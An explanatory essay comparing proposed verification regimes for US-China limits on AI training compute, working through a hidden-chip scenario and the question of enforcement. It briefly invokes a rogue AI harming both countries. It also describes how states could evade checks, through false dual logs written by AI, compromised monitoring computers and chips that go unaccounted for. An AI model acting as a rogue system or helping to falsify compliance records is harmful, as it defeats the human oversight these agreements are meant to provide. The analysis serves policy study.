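The first three layers would record continuously between visits. Baker and colleagues think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance alone, so if one failed, the others could make up for it. They address the weakest-part problem by using several layers to guard against each way of cheating. If six independent layers each had a 50% chance of exposing a violation, there would be a 98% chance that at least one would expose it.

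The layers may not be fully independent. Whistleblowing and interviews depend on the same employees, so a state that hires only loyal ones weakens both. The taps and the sensors may both need trusted computers to analyse their data, so an attacker who compromised those computers could disable two layers at once. A power meter at a declared site also records nothing at a hidden one. If only the three layers that rely on people can expose a hidden site, the 98% falls to 88%. If those three always succeed or fail together, it falls to 50%.

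Baker and colleagues think the three personnel-based layers could start with little preparation. They expect that a state could evade the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress in several areas, including chip designs that both sides can inspect, suitable taps and tamper-proof enclosures. They found a plausible way to address every problem they identified, but most of these solutions are still theoretical. The third layer has had some laboratory tests. Kimpson detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds, but only on a single chip.

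### Monitored sites and a low limit

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has the much narrower purpose of preventing superintelligence, possibly for decades. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP is lower than the training compute of some models that anyone can already download, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4×10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5×10^24 FLOP). People could keep using such models, but nobody could train another on that scale.

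The limit is a substitute for judging the safety of each project directly. Scher and Thiergart wrote earlier that an ideal agreement might approve each project on the basis of a safety case, a reasoned argument that a system is safe, but that AI safety is too poorly understood for this. The draft also bans research into better training algorithms and into anything that would make the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce that ban, since monitoring power use can't detect new research ideas.

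The proposed treaty would exempt groups of up to 16 H100-equivalents and training runs below 10^22 FLOP. All other chips would have to be in monitored facilities, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. Chips with tamper-resistant controls would come later and allow more kinds of work with fewer inspections. The version of the treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* requires operators to switch off chips when inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing.

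Scher and colleagues believe this agreement would be technically sufficient to hold off superintelligence if governments adopted it today, although better algorithms could weaken it. They concede that the political will is missing, and that the agreement would end the United States' lead, risk leaking sensitive information and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. Their confidence is easier to accept because the agreement leaves nobody a legitimate reason to run a large training job, so fairly crude verification methods will do.

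### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a story about what its authors think should happen. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 while AI development continues. A summary, *AI Futures Project releases Plan A* (2026), describes fast growth in the early 2030s, then a mid-decade pause once models match human geniuses, so that researchers can work on making them safe.

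Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares the rules for chips to those for addictive medicines. Chip factories, the companies that buy from them and the data centres that house the chips would have to register and accept inspections. Buyers would need permission to resell chips. Data centres that train models would publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and would have to be able to prove they were running the code they claimed. Software on the chips would eventually let either government stop them at any time.

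The plan starts by verifying that chips only run approved models and adds verification of training later, because proving what a training run did is harder. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting most technical and political effort into inference-only checks. These checks could support a pause on training, but verifying training would let some of it continue under agreed rules.

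Phones and laptops would be exempt. By the plan's estimate, training one frontier model would require linking 5 to 10% of all those in the world, which no government could do secretly. If production were on course to roughly double, governments might tax the devices or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they couldn't train AI.

The summary estimates that the verification technology would take one to two years to develop, and that computing that nobody can track would become feasible in about ten years. Astral Codex Ten cautions that the remote stop might not be ready in time, in which case data centres would need cruder kill switches. Even in the story, politicians don't take up the plan until 2028 or 2029.

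### Inspectors inside the laboratory

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) argues that two governments could begin without new technology. Under its "whole-lab inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could freely question employees and examine machines, and would have read-only access to company messages, work logs, code and records of compute use.

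With that much access, inspectors could check compliance with rules that they couldn't check from power readings. One such rule would bar AI systems from doing AI research on their own. Inspectors could look for violations by starting with the jobs that use the most compute. Another rule would restrict *post-training*, the later rounds of training that give a model particular skills, to approved subjects such as medicine.

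Under Choussat and Khoja's plan, inspectors would stay and the companies' own monitoring would keep running, so there would be no gap between visits. Choussat and Khoja write that most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors could use AI agents to search these records. The plan covers frontier companies and their data centres, but Choussat and Khoja do not discuss military data centres.

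### Declaration and warning

A far weaker agreement would only require each government to announce large training runs in advance and warn the other of dangerous incidents. It would need no inspectors or new devices, but in practice it would not cover anything a government chose not to report.

Several proposals for the current US-Chinese talks are close to this, or weaker. The Center for American Progress suggests an "AI red phone", an agreed definition of the threats that would justify slowing down, and a working group in which each side explains how it uses tests and restrictions to pace development. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects to treating the talks as an arms control negotiation. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* expects a flexible set of technical and political channels to emerge after at least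 one to two years, rather than a single arms control treaty. One obstacle is that Beijing has many agencies with an interest in AI but none with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models.

In September 2026, an American and a Chinese expert from a long-running dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University published recommendations on AI risks. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Melanie Sisson wants only humans to be able to launch AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang proposes a ban on AI deciding to use nuclear weapons, a shared definition of "meaningful human control", and a military hotline for AI incidents. As reported, the recommendations cover military uses and don't include a compute limit or inspections.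 Neither government has publicly endorsed them.

A hotline costs little to set up, but it only works if the other side answers. Chinese officials refused American calls about the "spy balloon" in February 2023. The Straits Times quotes Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University as saying that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has settled its response, which may take days.

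### One case under five agreements

Suppose a state has declared the running example's 100,000 chips at five sites. Monitoring fails at one site for two weeks, and the other side also suspects that the state has 20,000 undeclared chips somewhere.

In that time, the 20,000 chips at the unmonitored site could have done a tenth of a training run at the example's limit of 10^26 FLOP, or almost ten runs at the limit in MIRI's draft. If the state then moved the partly trained model to the hidden site, that site would need 131 days instead of 145 to finish the 10^26 FLOP run.

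| Agreement | After the two-week gap | On suspicion of 20,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| Six layers | Use whichever layers kept recording; interview the site's staff | Rely on informants, interviews and intelligence for a location |
| Monitored sites, low limit | Assume a forbidden run was possible; keep the chips off until inspectors regain access | Demand a challenge inspection; finding the chips proves a violation |
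| Plan A | Stop the chips as soon as monitoring fails; restart with an approved model | Keep looking, and count on declared developers staying ahead |
| Whole-lab inspection | Compare job logs, messages and engineers' accounts of the two weeks | Compare chip makers' sales with declared chips; look for staff or code leaving the companies |
| Declaration and warning | Nothing to repair, because nobody was monitoring | Ask the other government, and use satellites and spies |

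Under the layered scheme, the verifier can deal well with the gap if only one kind of monitoring equipment failed. If a network tap broke, for example, the verifier would still have the chip logs and the power readings. If a fire or an attack disabled all the monitoring equipment at the site, the verifier would depend on what the staff said. The chips might also have been destroyed, which would reduce the concern.

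Under the draft agreement, inspectors are always present, so a two-week gap would probably mean that the state had expelled them. The other parties could treat that as a breach without knowing what the chips had computed. The hidden chips are harder to deal with because they could pass 10^24 FLOP in about 35 hours. A challenge inspection would almost certainly come too late to prevent the first forbidden run, but it could still prevent later ones.

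One advantage of Plan A is that it limits how a state could use a model trained secretly during the gap. As long as declared chips may run only approved models, the state could not openly run the secret model on them. It would have to use hidden chips, and 20,000 chips can run far fewer copies than 100,000. Plan A can tolerate a hidden site of this size while declared developers are growing quickly, but less easily during the planned pause in the mid-2030s. The site might not need many researchers, because Plan A would require companies to publish the research behind their models.

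Whole-lab inspectors would learn most about the two weeks, since a false account would have to agree with thousands of messages and log entries. They would be much less able to find the hidden chips. Choussat and Khoja think auditing the main chip suppliers would let both countries measure with confidence how many chips exist. But at an annual failure rate of 0.45%, about 90,000 of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents would break each year. If the records lost track of fewer than a quarter of those, 20,000 chips could be unaccounted for.

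With only declarations and warnings, the other government would have no right to visit either place. Slow answers on a hotline would matter little during a training run that lasts for months, but the answer would be a denial, and the other government would have no way to test it. A false denial might still be useful later if a defector or satellite images showed it was false.

### Would a rival let the inspectors in?

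Choussat and Khoja argue that governments could accept some monitoring that exposes secrets. In their view, knowledge already flows out of AI companies as employees change jobs, publish research and post breakthroughs on internal chat. A determined state could get much of the rest by bribing staff or hacking, so opening the files to its inspectors would give away little more. Each government would also want to know what the other was doing, because a rogue AI or AI-assisted terrorism could harm both wherever it began. Many people who favour a slowdown think it must wait for better technology. As Choussat and Khoja summarise their reasoning, governments will refuse any monitoring that exposes secrets, and the tools that protect secrets are not yet secure against a state, which could extract keys from chips or alter their memory with a laser.

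The argument about leaks is stronger for companies than for governments. A state may tolerate some theft of commercial methods and still refuse to show a rival what its intelligence services compute. Standing permission to read an entire code archive is also very different from what a spy manages to steal. Choussat and Khoja point out that American and Russian inspectors entered each other's military bases to count warheads. But the host could cover the warheads to hide their design, and giving inspectors a company's code is more like giving them the warheads' blueprints.

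Inspectors could also be shown false records. In a contest between states, a government could help its companies keep two sets of logs, one real and one false. Having inspectors on site would make this difficult, because they could ask an engineer about yesterday's failed experiment and check the answer against the machine. Keeping up the deception for years would take a lot of work, though AI systems could now write much of the false record.

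The alternative is to ask the prover for as little as possible. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by Amodo, the firm that tested memory wipes, lists narrow claims that equipment might confirm, such as that the model in use on certain chips has passed agreed tests, or that a training run follows agreed code and data. Some tools can serve several rules, but others work for only one claim, so Amodo wants companies and governments to say which claims they care about most. Waiting for the technology before settling on a rule is therefore a poor plan, because engineers may need to know the rule before they can choose which tools to finish.

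There is some evidence on what China might accept. The essay *Local detours on a narrow path* points out that IAEA inspectors already work in China under a treaty, alongside two Chinese nuclear bodies, and considers this a useful precedent. It also warns that Chinese regulators can lack the independence or power to enforce even national law consistently. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western researchers, treat oversight, technical proofs and infrastructure checks as complementary approaches. They expect that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research, testing and talks with officials and industry. The paper shows that experts from both countries were willing to include oversight among the approaches, though this falls well short of an offer to admit inspectors.

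An agreement would still be possible if companies refused to open their files, because inspectors can confirm that a data centre has no power without reading anyone's code. It would be more expensive, though, because the chips would sit idle. David (in Somerville) says the unfinished verification tools would let data centres turn back on after such a shutdown. Intrusive inspection could let them restart earlier. Until the tools were ready, governments would have to choose between leaving chips idle and exposing secrets, and a government frightened enough to want a pause might prefer to leave the chips idle.

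### Who acts on the evidence?

Even if a defector, a satellite picture and a gap in the sales records all point to one warehouse, officials still have to decide whether they have found a secret cluster or a bookkeeping error, and then act. Critics of Plan A object that evidence does not guarantee enforcement. A regulator who approved a project, or a leader who staked a career on the agreement, has a strong motive to explain an alarm away. The IAEA's board took about 15 months to refer Iran to the Security Council, although everyone knew that inspectors were shut out.

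One reply is that the right incentives make courage less necessary. Plan A would put each side's newest computers within the other's reach, so a government that openly broke the deal could expect to lose the chips it hoped to win with. This would be a good deterrent against open defection, but it would do much less to deter a secret project that the other side only half suspects, because few governments would attack a data centre over a discrepancy in sales records.

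Negotiators can also fix the response in advance, for instance by having chips stop whenever monitoring stops. That would deal with the unmonitored site in the example without anyone making an accusation. People would still have to decide how to respond to the hidden chips. Scher and colleagues list sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, disruption of the forbidden project. Choussat and Khoja add that if a country refused or revoked access, the other could restrict its chip supplies or sabotage its training runs. Any of these responses could start the kind of conflict the agreement was supposed to prevent, so officials would want to be very sure of a violation first.

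The designs also differ over who may shut down the chips. Under Plan A, either government could eventually do so alone, which is fast, but a government could also use that power to win an unrelated dispute. Baker and colleagues are wary of tools that both verify and enforce, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. If the accused state is one of those parties, it may be able to block the action. MIRI's draft could have the same problem, because the United States and China would be the only initial members of its executive council. The draft does support each country's own evidence gathering, so if the council deadlocked, a government could still decide for itself whether to keep complying.
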